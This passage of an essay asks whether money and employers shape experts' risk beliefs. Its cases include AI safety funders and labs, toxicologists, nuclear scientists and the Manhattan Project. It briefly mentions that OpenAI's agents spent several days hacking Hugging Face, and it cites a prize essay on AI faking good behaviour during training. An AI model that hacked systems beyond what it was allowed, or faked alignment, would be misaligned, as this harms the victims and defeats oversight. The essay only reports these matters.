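Critics often bring up Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom MIRI has paid about $600,000 a year. His defenders think he could earn as much by writing about something else. Yudkowsky has said that a donor also gave him cryptocurrency, partly so that he would have enough savings to speak freely or change his mind. He points out that he has changed MIRI's mission twice, first when he decided in 2001 that AI might need aligning, and again in the early 2020s when he gave up on technical work succeeding in time. MIRI survived both changes, but both were towards greater alarm, so they are weak evidence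 that its donors would keep funding it if he stopped being alarmed.

### The charge that sceptics and developers are paid to be calm

Much more money depends on AI development continuing than on research and advocacy about its risks. Many lab employees own shares worth millions of dollars, and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz run a firm that invests in AI. If a nonprofit salary can bias a safety researcher's judgement, these holdings should bias their owners' judgement at least as much.

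Critics have made an argument like the one about MIRI against Mechanize, a start-up that wants to speed up the automation of work. Its founders could become extremely rich if it succeeds. One of them replied that he had argued against AI risk in hundreds of posts and conversations from 2023 onwards, before he had any plan to start an AI company. Yudkowsky's defenders use the same kind of evidence, and it deserves the same weight in both cases. It suggests that both men chose work that fitted their existing views, but it doesn't rule out that money has since made either of them less willing to reconsider.

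The Mechanize founder also argued that people overestimate how much money influences opinions. Many billionaires support higher taxes on themselves, which makes sense because one person's support barely changes their own tax bill. Like the Anthropic employee who had pledged half their shares to charity, he thought social groups influence people much more than money does.

That argument is weaker for people whose decisions can affect a share price. It also assumes that people adopt a belief because it will earn them money, whereas in Akerlof and Dickens's theory they adopt one to feel better about a job they already have.

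Sceptical academics are harder to accuse of a financial motive, because many own no shares in AI companies and some get no company money. In the AI Impacts survey, academics and industry researchers gave the same median estimate of extinction risk. Company grants to universities could help explain this, but nobody has compared the estimates of professors who take such grants with those of professors who don't.

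### Whether labs' warnings are advertising or a bid to shut out rivals

Labs' warnings could be self-interested in two ways, as advertising or as a bid for rules that shut out rivals. When governments propose strict rules, a lab that only wants publicity would resist them, while one that hopes to shut out rivals would help to get them passed.

OpenAI fits the second explanation badly. Altman has warned about catastrophe, but the company's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund the main campaign against strict regulation. According to Gage, that campaign's backers believe, among other things, that regulation entrenches incumbents. If Brockman agrees, he has been spending millions to fight rules that he thinks would protect his own company. OpenAI's warnings may still be meant to attract publicity. Brockman was giving his own money, so he and Altman may also simply disagree.

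Anthropic has paid for a campaign for stronger rules, which could reflect sincere worry or an attempt to shut out rivals. It asks for compulsory testing of models that pose catastrophic risks, independent evaluation, fines, and ultimately a way for governments to slow or block a dangerous model. These rules would apply to its own products, which helps a little in telling the two motives apart.

Rules can still favour the companies they apply to. If compliance cost $50 million a year, that would be 0.1 percent of revenue for a company with sales of $50 billion and 25 percent for one with sales of $200 million. But if the rules covered only the most capable models, most small companies wouldn't have to comply, and the cost would fall on Anthropic and a few similarly rich rivals. The main losers might be smaller companies trying to reach the frontier and developers who give powerful models away,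 since they have little revenue to pay for tests.

Anthropic also wants tighter controls on exports of advanced chips and a crackdown on rivals that train their models on the output of American ones. It would gain from both even if AI posed no risk of catastrophe, so its support for them is weak evidence that it is worried. Its support for a government power to block its own models is better evidence, though it would be stronger if a law granting that power were about to pass.

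Chatbot subscribers took the charge of self-interest to court on 18 September 2026, when they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had in effect formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

AI labs have some economic reason to slow down together, since each could save money without falling behind the others. Customers would wait longer for better products.

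But executives may say similar things because they have an agreement, the same interests, or the same fears, and their public statements don't show which. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from competition law so that labs could talk about safety. It would be odd for someone running a secret cartel to draw the government's attention to it. Altman had said that safety work needn't wait for an exemption. Whatever the courts decide, the suit has made it riskier for lab leaders to call for a slowdown, so those who have done so since September deserve a little more credit.

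### Funding effects in medicine and AI

Medical researchers have measured the funding effect, the tendency of studies to reach conclusions that suit whoever paid for them. The standard reference is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017), a review for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. It combined 75 papers that compared drug and device studies with different sponsors.

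Studies sponsored by manufacturers were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 60 of every 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 80 of every 100 sponsored ones would. The plausible range for the second ratio was 1.19 to 1.51, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. There was too little evidence to tell whether sponsored studies also differed in their findings on side effects.

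Sponsored studies did no worse on the usual checks for bias, and did better at keeping patients and doctors unaware of who was getting which treatment. But their conclusions were less likely to agree with their results. Sponsors can also get a favourable answer by comparing a drug with a weak alternative, or by not publishing disappointing trials. Some of the difference may be innocent, because companies prefer to test products they have good reason to think will work.

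No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether funding predicts conclusions in research on AI risk, and the medical figures can't be assumed to apply there. A lab that tests its own model is much like a drug company testing its own drug, since it profits if the model passes. Coefficient doesn't profit if AI turns out to be dangerous, but it has staked its reputation and a billion dollars a year on the possibility.

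Researchers could now collect reports on the same models by labs, by groups that Coefficient funds, and by academics funded by neither, remove the names, and ask readers to rate how alarming each conclusion is. The readers should also rate the raw results separately. If the groups found similar behaviour but drew different conclusions, funding or prior outlook would be the likely reason.

It would be hard to find enough authors without ties to either source. After OpenAI's agents spent several days hacking the AI company Hugging Face, Redwood Research's chief scientist helped conduct an independent investigation. Redwood is independent of OpenAI, but it has a grant of more than $70 million from Coefficient. A critic could reasonably ask for a third investigator, but that investigator would also need funding.

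### Paying critics

Some funders have offered money for arguments that their views on AI were wrong. In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that substantially changed its probability estimates, including its 15 percent estimate that AGI, if developed, would lead to a catastrophe because it had the wrong goals. Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, collapsed that November, before the deadline for entries.

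Open Philanthropy held a smaller AI Worldviews Contest in 2023. Entrants addressed either the chance of AGI by 2043 or, assuming AGI arrived by 2070, the chance of catastrophe from losing control of it. Six winners shared $225,000.

The two first prizes, of $50,000 each, went to essays that challenged the funder's assumptions. Halperin, Mazlish and Chow argued in *AGI and the EMH* that people who expected AI to make them very rich or kill them soon would save less and borrow more, which would push up interest rates. Because long-term rates were low, they concluded that investors didn't expect either outcome within about 30 years. Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* disputed a common argument that AI's abilities will suddenly outrun its good behaviour, as human abilities supposedly outran what evolution had selected for. A second-prize essay argued that AI systems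 have less than a 1 percent chance of learning by default to fake good behaviour during training.

Most of the winning essays gave reasons to worry less or to expect AGI later, so the judges were willing to reward disagreement. The judges said they didn't endorse every argument they had rewarded, and Open Philanthropy did not report any change in its own estimates when it announced the winners.

The funder's outlook has since moved in the opposite direction to most of the winning essays. Its head of AI safety grantmaking now expects transformative AI sooner than before, citing faster progress, AI agents that write code, frontier labs' revenue and personal experience of using AI. These are reasonable grounds for changing one's mind, but the funder changed its view because of events, and apparently not because of the essays. Nobody can tell from the contest whether a good argument for worrying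 less would have reduced its spending.

Prizes may also be a poor way to get sustained criticism. The whole prize fund was less than a third of what one mid-level lab researcher earned in a year, and a critic can't plan a career around winning. Someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated could do more with a salary for five years, access to the same models as safety researchers, and a promise that their pay won't depend on their conclusions.

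Long-term funding has supported some people who came to disagree with much of the safety community. The three founders of Mechanize, a company that many safety researchers consider reckless, had all worked at Epoch AI, which Coefficient supported. After they left, Coefficient gave Epoch more than twice as much as in the previous four years. Working at Epoch evidently didn't force the founders to agree with its main funder, although they had to find other investors to act on their views.

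## Risk beliefs and employers in other expert fields

Companies in other fields also employ experts to judge the dangers of what they make. Chemical manufacturers employ toxicologists, for example, and nuclear laboratories employ physicists. In several of these fields, researchers have asked experts the same questions about a hazard and compared the answers by employer. Experts who worked for the hazard's producers generally saw less danger in it than those who worked elsewhere.

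### Cancer risks at work

In the late 1970s the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration proposed general rules for deciding which substances cause cancer, and experts disagreed about the science behind them. In *The Interplay of Science and Values in Assessing and Regulating Environmental Risks*, Lynn (1986) tested whether experts' views on such questions varied with their employers, by interviewing 136 specialists in workplace hazards (occupational physicians and industrial hygienists) from industry, government and universities.

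One question was whether a substance conclusively shown to cause tumours in animals should count as a cancer risk to people. Sixty-nine percent of government experts said it should, compared with 52 percent of university experts and 27 percent of industry experts. Lynn also asked whether carcinogens have a threshold, a dose below which they do no harm. Eighty percent of industry experts and most academics thought so, but only 37 percent of government experts did. On both questions, most industry experts chose the answer that would justify looser rules. The groups averaged only about 45 people, so the true gaps between industry and government could easily be 20 points larger or smaller than those measured, but the measured gaps are very unlikely to be due to chance.

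A National Academy of Sciences committee had found no conclusive biological evidence for or against thresholds, so none of these experts was contradicting established facts. Most industry experts accepted regulation. Eighty-nine percent supported reducing cancer risks even if prices rose, and 67 percent wanted to leave the rules protecting workers from cancer unchanged. But 80 percent of government experts wanted stricter rules.

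Politics could explain some of this. Seventy-four percent of the industry experts voted for Ronald Reagan in 1980. Among those who told Lynn how they voted, 31 of the 49 who believed in thresholds chose Reagan, compared with 8 of the 26 who didn't believe in them. Lynn adjusted for age, sex, region, religion and family background, but didn't separate the effect of politics from that of employer.

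Politics and belief can be correlated even when politics has no effect on belief. Suppose 74 of 100 industry experts and 30 of 100 government experts voted for Reagan, and that 80 percent of the industry experts and 37 percent of the government experts believe in thresholds, regardless of how they voted. About 60 percent of the believers would then be Reagan voters, against 41 percent of the non-believers, purely because industry has more Reagan voters and more believers. The difference in Lynn's data was larger, 63 percent against 31, which is weak evidence that politics mattered too. But 75 people are too few to be sure, and conservatives may have preferred industry jobs in the first place.

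Lynn also found that older academics were more likely than younger ones to believe in thresholds. Lynn thought the older group had entered the field when exposures were so high that the right advice seemed obvious, and later rules may have struck them as overprotective. AI researchers who trained when the technology barely worked may have a similar reason to find talk of catastrophe excessive.

### Doubting inconvenient results

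Neil, Malmfors and Slovic's *Intuitive Toxicology*, a short version of a 1992 article, describes a survey of 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology. Members who worked in industry saw chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government did, though the short version gives only the direction of this difference. Later surveys found similar links in Britain and Canada. *Evaluating Chemical Risks* found that British toxicologists in industry had more favourable attitudes to chemicals than those in universities. *Intuitive toxicology II*, by Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues (1995), found that Canadian toxicologists' technical judgements were related to their employer, gender and general outlook on the world.

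The American toxicologists in industry had somewhat more confidence than their colleagues in animal tests as a guide to human health. But when a test pointed to cancer, they tended to be less confident than their colleagues that the result applied to people. A general distrust of animal tests would have made them less confident in both cases. Members of the public, by contrast, trusted animal studies much more when the studies found cancer.

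This looks like motivated reasoning, though it could be partly sensible. Someone with good reason to think most chemicals are safe should be a little suspicious of a test result suggesting that one is harmful, just as a doctor might repeat a test after a surprising result. Whether the toxicologists' suspicion was reasonable depends on where their initial confidence came from, which the survey didn't cover.

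Researchers could look for the same habit in AI by describing one method of testing models to lab staff and safety researchers. They would tell a random half of each group that a model had passed and the other half that it had failed, then ask everyone how much they trusted the method. If lab staff trusted it more after a pass and safety researchers trusted it more after a failure, each group would be discounting the results it didn't expect or didn't want.

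### Nuclear waste

Scientists' views on nuclear risks varied with both their discipline and their employer. Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993), in *Politics and scientific expertise*, studied 1,011 scientists and engineers and found that life scientists saw greater risks in nuclear energy and waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Whatever their discipline, scientists at universities and in state or local government tended to see greater risks than business consultants and scientists at federal organisations or private laboratories.

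Federal scientists were among the less worried here, whereas Lynn's government experts were the most cautious. This is probably because the federal government produces nuclear waste itself, at weapons plants and laboratories. Working for the government may matter less than whether the employer creates the hazard or protects people from it.

The disciplines may differ simply because they know different things. Life scientists know more about what radiation does to living tissue, and engineers know more about how to contain it, so each group may be reasoning well from the part of the problem it understands. But the life scientists were also more strongly opposed to imposing risks on people who hadn't agreed to them, and that moral view could affect how large a risk seems. Similarly, someone who is angry that AI companies are risking other people's lives may give a higher probability of catastrophe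 than their evidence supports.

Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues, in *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*, analysed what appear to be the same 1,011 people, members of a national scientific association who lived in Colorado and New Mexico. Sandia National Laboratories, a federal nuclear laboratory, paid for the work. About two thirds of the scientists surveyed returned the questionnaire. Twenty-five percent thought the permanent storage of nuclear waste posed "extreme" or "a lot of" risk, compared with 69 percent of members of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, in the same states. That gap is as large as any of Lynn's, but people join an environmental group because they worry about the environment, so the gap is probably weak evidence of how membership affects their views.

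Jenkins-Smith and colleagues found no discernible difference between the liberal and conservative scientists after controlling for their other beliefs. This is limited evidence against an effect of politics, because those beliefs included whether existing technology could make the waste acceptably safe. If conservatives worried less because they trusted the technology more, comparing only people with equal trust would hide the effect. The analysis also left out employers. By contrast, Rothman and Lichter (1987) argued in *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy* that some elite groups' fear of new technologies partly expressed a broader criticism of American society. None of these studies shows whether politics or employer matters more.

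### What scientists believe and what they recommend

As with chemicals, scientists disagree about whether radiation has a threshold dose below which it does not cause cancer. In *From Experts' Beliefs to Safety Standards*, Barke, Silva and Jenkins-Smith (2006) surveyed 872 scientists at four US national laboratories and 865 members of the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns on nuclear safety. All had a master's degree or a doctorate. Seventy percent of the laboratory scientists thought a threshold was the most likely relationship between low doses and cancer, compared with 48 percent of the Union's members.

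Barke and colleagues then asked which relationship the government should assume when it sets safety standards. Although the two groups read the evidence differently, about half of each chose a more cautious relationship than the one they thought correct, and fewer than 1 percent chose a less cautious one. Similarly, a lab employee and a safety campaigner could both support strict rules for AI and still disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is.

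In 2005, a National Academy of Sciences committee concluded that the evidence had grown stronger for a different relationship, in which the risk shrinks in proportion to the dose but never quite disappears. If the committee was right, most of the laboratory scientists were too optimistic about low doses, but so was nearly half of a group that had joined an organisation known for its worries about nuclear power. Outside evidence is needed to detect an error that both groups share, because comparing them shows only how they differ.

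Barke and colleagues suggest that self-selection, co-workers' influence and the organisations' interests could all have contributed to the gap, but their survey can't show how much each did.

### Philosophers who believe in God

Sorting is easier to see in the philosophy of religion, where many people had a view on whether God exists long before they took a job in the field. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 72 percent of the 47 specialists in philosophy of religion were theists, compared with 12 percent of the other philosophers. *Religious beliefs and philosophical views* (De Cruz 2018) lists two later surveys with somewhat smaller gaps. In one, 73 percent of specialists and 24 percent of other philosophers were theists, and in the other, 61 percent and 15 percent were.

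The 2009 figures imply that about a quarter of the theists specialised in philosophy of religion, compared with fewer than 2 percent of everyone else. If nobody had changed their mind about God, theists would have been about 15 times as likely as the others to choose the subject.

Atheists and believers can both cite expert opinion about God. *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* reports that about 67 percent of respondents to *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers's survey of 1,785 philosophers, accepted or leaned towards atheism, but it argues against treating this as an expert verdict that the case for God is weak. Believers can point out that most philosophers who specialize in the arguments about God, and presumably know them best, disagree with their colleagues. But if those specialists were believers before they studied the arguments, their agreement is weak evidence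 that the arguments are good. The same doubt applies to the claim that AI must be dangerous because the people who have studied its dangers most closely are the most worried.

De Cruz asked 139 philosophers of religion why they had chosen the subject and whether their beliefs had changed. About 44 percent mentioned their upbringing, religious identity or religious experience, and 33 percent an interest in the philosophical questions. Only 7 percent, all of them Christians, said they wanted to defend or spread their faith. The subject also attracted some people who had lost their faith. One atheist professor had stopped believing during a first-year philosophy course and had been trying to understand what happened ever since.

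Of the 85 theists, only 11 had once been atheists or agnostics. In the whole sample, 17 people had moved from religious belief to atheism or agnosticism and 13 had moved the other way, so the group would have been slightly more religious if nobody had changed their mind. Studying philosophy therefore doesn't seem to have made these specialists believers, and most of the gap between them and other philosophers probably comes from who chose the subject.

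These answers have weaknesses. De Cruz recruited volunteers through a mailing list and blogs, who were recalling beliefs from years or decades earlier. Many of those who lost their faith did so as undergraduates, before they specialised in anything. People who stopped believing and then moved to another branch of philosophy wouldn't have been in the sample, so the true number who lost their faith could be higher.

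The work still changed the way many of them held their beliefs. Twenty-three said their views had become better grounded or more sophisticated, and 22 said they had become less dogmatic. De Cruz also cites studies in which theist and atheist philosophers rated arguments for their own position on God's existence more highly. A belief someone held before taking a job can still affect how they judge evidence in that job.

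### How far the comparison with AI goes

In these surveys, employees leaned towards the conclusion that suited their employer, much as the results of company-sponsored drug trials tend to favour the sponsor, and specialists leaned towards the belief that makes their subject important. The largest gap was between philosophers of religion and other philosophers, at about 61 percentage points. The gaps between industry and government experts on Lynn's two questions about carcinogens were a little over 40 points, and the gap over radiation thresholds was about 22. The questions are too different for an exact comparison, but a person can practise toxicology for almost any employer, whereas few people would devote a career to God or AI catastrophe unless the subject already interested them.

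None of these studies measured people's beliefs before they took the job. De Cruz came closest, by asking people to remember their earlier beliefs. Bourget and Chalmers tracked how philosophers' views had changed since 2009, which is the right method, but they were already philosophers when the tracking began. Nobody seems to have followed toxicologists from university into industry and government, although that would have been fairly simple.

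The most serious flaw in the comparison with AI is that toxicologists can check many of their judgements against observed harm. If a factory's workers get far more cancer than other people, an industry toxicologist who called a chemical used there safe will have trouble defending that view, and will probably be more careful next time. People who estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe get no such correction, so an employer or a social circle might pull their beliefs further from the truth.

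But many of these gaps concern questions that data couldn't settle either, such as whether a tiny dose does any harm. *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* argues that scientists' values influence their views particularly when they work at the limits of their expertise. Toxicologists' answers about tiny doses are therefore a better guide to AI than their everyday judgements.

The direction of the bias doesn't carry over as easily to AI. Some frontier labs attract people who fear that AI will end civilisation, whereas chemical companies don't usually attract staff with that fear about chemicals. This may be one reason why the AI Impacts survey found the same median estimate of extinction risk in industry and universities, whereas Lynn found large differences between the two.

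Philosophers of religion are more like AI researchers, because neither group can check who is right. But the philosophers can often say whether their belief or their career came first, because many grew up in religious families. Few people grow up with a view on AI risk, so someone who goes from a campus group to a safety fellowship within a couple of years may not know whether the belief led to the career or the other way round.

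## Nuclear physicists and the atomic bomb

The surveys of toxicologists and nuclear scientists compared people with different employers. The Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, allows a comparison within one organisation, because the US Army ran several laboratories and staffed them with similarly trained people. In the summer of 1945, scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago organised against a surprise atomic attack on Japan. Scientists at Los Alamos in New Mexico, who were designing and assembling the bombs, hardly protested until after the war.

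The Chicago scientists' main task had been to work out how to produce plutonium, one of the two bomb materials. By 1945 they had largely solved the big problems and had time to think about what would come next, according to *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002). John Simpson, a young physicist there, recalled that junior staff held discussions despite army orders to meet only in twos and threes. They didn't know that their senior colleagues were already debating the same questions.

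### What the Chicago scientists asked for

On 2 June 1945 Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, told his staff about the Interim Committee, which advised the secretary of war on atomic energy. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, this briefing set off a burst of activity. Nine days later a committee of seven, chaired by the physicist James Franck, finished a report.

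In *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued that secrecy would protect the United States for only a few years, because foreign physicists already knew the basic facts. They thought that only an international agreement, not a bigger stockpile, could prevent a sudden attack, and that other countries would hardly trust a nation that had secretly prepared such a weapon and used it without warning. The committee therefore wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb first, in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of the United Nations. It didn't rule out bombing Japan afterwards if Japan refused to surrender and other nations approved.

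A panel of the scientists Arthur Compton, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, disagreed. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons, June 16, 1945*, they said they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. Yet they also disclaimed any "special competence" in political, social and military problems.

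### One poll with three readings

In July, Arthur Compton had the chemist Farrington Daniels poll the Chicago staff. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported 150 votes:

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
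| Give an experimental demonstration in the US with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but don't use it as a weapon | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it secret and don't use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Colonel Kenneth Nichols, an army officer who helped run the project, added the first two rows and later wrote that 61 percent favoured using the bomb against Japan in a military setting. Howard Gest, a chemist who signed a petition at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, endorsed a different reading in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, which added the second and third rows to find that 72 percent wanted a demonstration first. Mitchell writes in *The First Nuclear Protest* that over 80 percent favoured a demonstration, a figure that requires adding the fourth row too.

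All three totals include the 69 people who chose a "military demonstration in Japan". It was unclear from the ballot whether that meant bombing a naval base or an empty bay, so some of them may have voted for an attack and others for a warning. But Nichols was wrong to tell his superiors that the poll supported the existing plans. Those plans offered no new chance to surrender before the bomb fell on a city, and only the first option on the ballot was compatible with them.

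The people who didn't vote probably wouldn't have changed this result. Daniels estimated that about two thirds of the eligible academic staff took part, so roughly 75 didn't. Even if all 75 had preferred the first option, only 98 of 225 people, or 44 percent, would have supported it. A more serious problem is that section chiefs showed the questions to "some" members of their groups and could have chosen whom to ask. The date is also uncertain. Daniels gives it as Thursday 18 July, but 18 July was a Wednesday, and JF Ptak Science Books (2008) places the poll before the first bomb test on 16 July.

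For a comparison between sites, the largest gap is that nobody gave Los Alamos the same ballot.

### How officials stopped the petition

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist, helped start the atomic bomb project by drafting Albert Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt. In July 1945 he tried to restrain the bomb's use. Fifty-nine people signed *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (1945), a strongly worded first version that he never submitted. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), accepted that atomic attacks might be effective but asked President Truman not to allow them unless Japan had heard the surrender terms in detail and refused. The archivist Gene Dannen counted seventy signers in Chicago.

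The physicist Eugene Wigner took a copy of the petition to Oak Ridge, where at least 67 people signed a version asking for a demonstration. Military authorities then stopped its circulation, arguing that it revealed a bomb was nearly ready. Gest found about 152 signatures in the archives across the versions.

At Los Alamos, Edward Teller was expected to collect signatures for Leo Szilard's petition but didn't. He later said that Oppenheimer had talked him out of it and that he was ashamed of having listened, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). But in his letter at the time, *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request* (Teller, 1945), he wrote that Szilard's objections hadn't really convinced him and that using the bomb in combat "might even be the best thing", because it would show people that another war would be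 fatal. *martian perspectives* (2012) cites the historian Robert Crease, who regarded Teller's later claims to have opposed the bombing of Hiroshima as revisionism. Other scientists' recollections of their own dissent probably include similar revisions.

Szilard handed the Chicago petition to Arthur Compton on 19 July. Compton passed it to Nichols, who sent it on 25 July to General Leslie Groves, the head of the project. It reached the office of the secretary of war on 1 August. Officials there saw no purpose in forwarding it to the White House, particularly as Truman was still abroad. The secretary's assistant put the petition in a secret file, and Truman never saw it. The first bomb destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August. Gest thinks the petition couldn't have stopped the bombing because the project had too much momentum. Groves nevertheless took Szilard seriously enough to write to Winston Churchill's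 science adviser seeking evidence against him, as *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* (Groves, 1945) records.

### Why Los Alamos was quieter

In Schneider's model, the two laboratories would have behaved differently because they had attracted different people. Joining a remote laboratory to design a bomb may well have put off more doubters than joining a reactor project in a big city. But Oppenheimer recruited from universities across the country, and Atomic Archive notes that some of his staff came from the Chicago laboratory. Szilard, Wigner and Teller were all Hungarian émigré physicists, but only Szilard and Wigner signed the petition. Robert Wilson, who headed the research division at Los Alamos, had been a pacifist before the war.

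Evidence from Oak Ridge adds a little support for the recruitment explanation. Gest's chemistry group, which backed the petition strongly, had moved there from Chicago in 1943, so its members may have brought Chicago's outlook with them. At least 12 of the 70 Chicago signers worked in biology or health, fields that Los Alamos needed less. In the later survey on nuclear waste, life scientists saw more danger than physicists did. But without a breakdown of the whole Chicago staff by field, we can't tell whether life scientists there were more likely to sign.

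There is better evidence that the work left little time for doubt. Wilson recalled in *A Reluctant Division Leader* that in March 1945 his division took on the measurements for the first bomb test, with three or four months to prepare. He wrote that they "pitched in with gusto" and remembered everyone as "hysterically busy". Richard Feynman, another Los Alamos physicist, later said that in the rush he forgot to think about why he had joined. Teller told Szilard that he worked on the bomb because the problems interested him.

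The same people became much more political once the work was done. The historian Alice Kimball Smith recalled in *Alice Kimball Smith's Interview*, from Voices of the Manhattan Project, that by the autumn of 1945 Los Alamos had a flourishing association of scientists who wanted international control of atomic energy. Oppenheimer called himself "a fellow worrier about the fix we are in" in *Farewell, Los Alamos*, his speech to the association on 2 November. Recruitment can't explain this change, since few people had joined or left. Their workload had fallen, but the government had also revealed the bomb's existence, and two bombs had destroyed cities.

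Differences in information are harder to judge. The Franck committee expected a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT in about ten years, but the first test reached roughly that power five weeks after its report. The committee also doubted that the first bombs would be powerful enough to break Japan's will. Los Alamos scientists knew more about the weapon, which may have made them more confident that it would end the war quickly. The committee's political forecast was more accurate. It thought other nations might overcome the American head start in three or four years, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

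Chicago's arguments did reach Los Alamos, however. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*, recorded in 1982, Wilson said that he had travelled to Chicago about once a month as a courier and passed on the discussions about a demonstration, though he didn't know of a formal proposal. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, whom Wilson called almost the conscience of the project, talked to people at Los Alamos about the danger of an arms race. Scientists at both laboratories knew little about Japan's situation. Smith stressed that even those at Los Alamos had little real information about the war, and that people later forgot how much they had feared what Japan might still do.

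How each director handled dissent probably mattered too. Arthur Compton and Oppenheimer both favoured using the bomb. Compton forwarded the Franck Report but undermined it with a covering memo in which, Byers points out, he wrongly claimed that it omitted two considerations. He also arranged the poll and passed on the petition. Oppenheimer discouraged discussion before it could lead to a report or petition.

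Wilson recalled that early in 1945 he put up notices for a meeting on the bomb's effects after the war. Oppenheimer warned him that security officers would make trouble, but came anyway and dominated the discussion. About 20 people asked why they were still building a bomb when the war in Europe was nearly won. Oppenheimer replied that the conference to found the United Nations would open in San Francisco in April, and that if the delegates designed a peace without knowing about the bomb, the military might keep it secret afterwards. The group agreed to finish the bomb and demonstrate it.

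Wilson called this a "rationalization", and the dates support him. The delegates signed the UN Charter on 26 June, almost three weeks before the first test, so the bomb came too late for the purpose that had justified it. Work at Los Alamos still continued at full speed. This is close to what Akerlof and Dickens would predict, though the people at the meeting had found a reason to think that finishing the bomb would make the world safer, rather than denying that it was dangerous.

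Teller was at least as gloomy as Szilard. He wrote that the work was so terrible that no protest would "save our souls", and that humanity had only a slim chance of survival. He disagreed with Szilard about whether any single weapon could be outlawed and whether scientists should have a say in its use. Judging from the documents, people at the different laboratories disagreed more about what they should do about the danger than about how large it was.

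The Manhattan Project is a single case, and its sites differed in too many ways to measure how much each difference mattered. It is still enough to refute the sweeping claim that an employer's interest alone decides whether experts speak out, since the army paid for the work at both Chicago and Los Alamos. Japan surrendered within days of the second bomb, and an arms race followed, so both those who supported using the bomb and those who warned against it can claim that events proved them right. Nobody tried a demonstration, so we don't know whether one would have ended the war or prevented the arms race.

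### The man who left

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, is famous for leaving on grounds of conscience. In *Rotblat Account*, he explained that he had joined because he feared a German bomb. In March 1944 he was shocked to hear Groves say that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year he learned that Germany had abandoned its project, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

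Joseph Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, thinks the British pushed him out of the Manhattan Project. Wellerstein (2012) summarises Brown's argument in *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*: Groves was quarrelling with the British over French scientists who wanted to return to Paris, and the head of the British team could make his life easier by removing members who weren't British. Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish citizenship. He published his own account only in 1985, and admitted then that he had left out personal matters. Brown takes these to include Rotblat's wife and family, who were trapped in occupied Poland.

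Both accounts may be partly true. The historian Stan Norris observed that Rotblat stayed for eight months after Groves's remark, which would be odd if the remark had driven him out. But The New York Review of Books reports that the remark wasn't what finally made him leave, and the news about Germany fits the timing better. If officials also wanted him gone, he gave up less by leaving than the famous version implies, and his departure is weaker evidence of how strongly he felt.

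Security officers also forbade Rotblat to discuss his reasons with anyone at Los Alamos, so his departure removed one doubter without his colleagues hearing why he left. From conversations before he left and long afterward, he concluded that those who shared his doubts had stayed mainly out of scientific curiosity, while others hoped to save American lives or feared for their careers. He thought most of the staff weren't troubled by moral scruples at all.

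### The hydrogen bomb and the Oppenheimer hearing

After the Soviet test in 1949, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that had taken over from the army, asked its scientific advisers about a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. On 30 October the advisory committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, recommended against one. One of its arguments, which the campaign group LASG attributes to the chemist James Conant, was that the danger to mankind "wholly outweighs any military advantage".

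Teller and Lawrence campaigned for the hydrogen bomb programme, arguing that the Soviet Union could build such a bomb too and that the United States couldn't risk coming second. Truman agreed with them in January 1950. The United States exploded its first hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a less advanced one nine months later. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, later wrote that American restraint wouldn't have stopped Stalin, which supports Teller's side.

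Scientists' views on using the atomic bomb in 1945 did not reliably predict their views on building the hydrogen bomb in 1949. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence had all recommended using the atomic bomb, but only Lawrence wanted to build the hydrogen bomb. Professional interests may explain some of this difference. Oppenheimer and Fermi had returned to academic posts, while Lawrence and Teller gained a second weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California, in 1952. But Teller had been enthusiastic about the hydrogen bomb since 1942, ten years before the laboratory was founded.

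Oppenheimer dropped his opposition to the hydrogen bomb after Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design in 1951. He later called the design so "technically sweet" that one had to go ahead. Smith, whose husband had sat on the advisory committee, said she didn't understand this remark. Oppenheimer may have again set aside his doubts because the problem was elegant. He may also have been responding reasonably to new evidence, since one of the earlier objections was that the bomb might not work.

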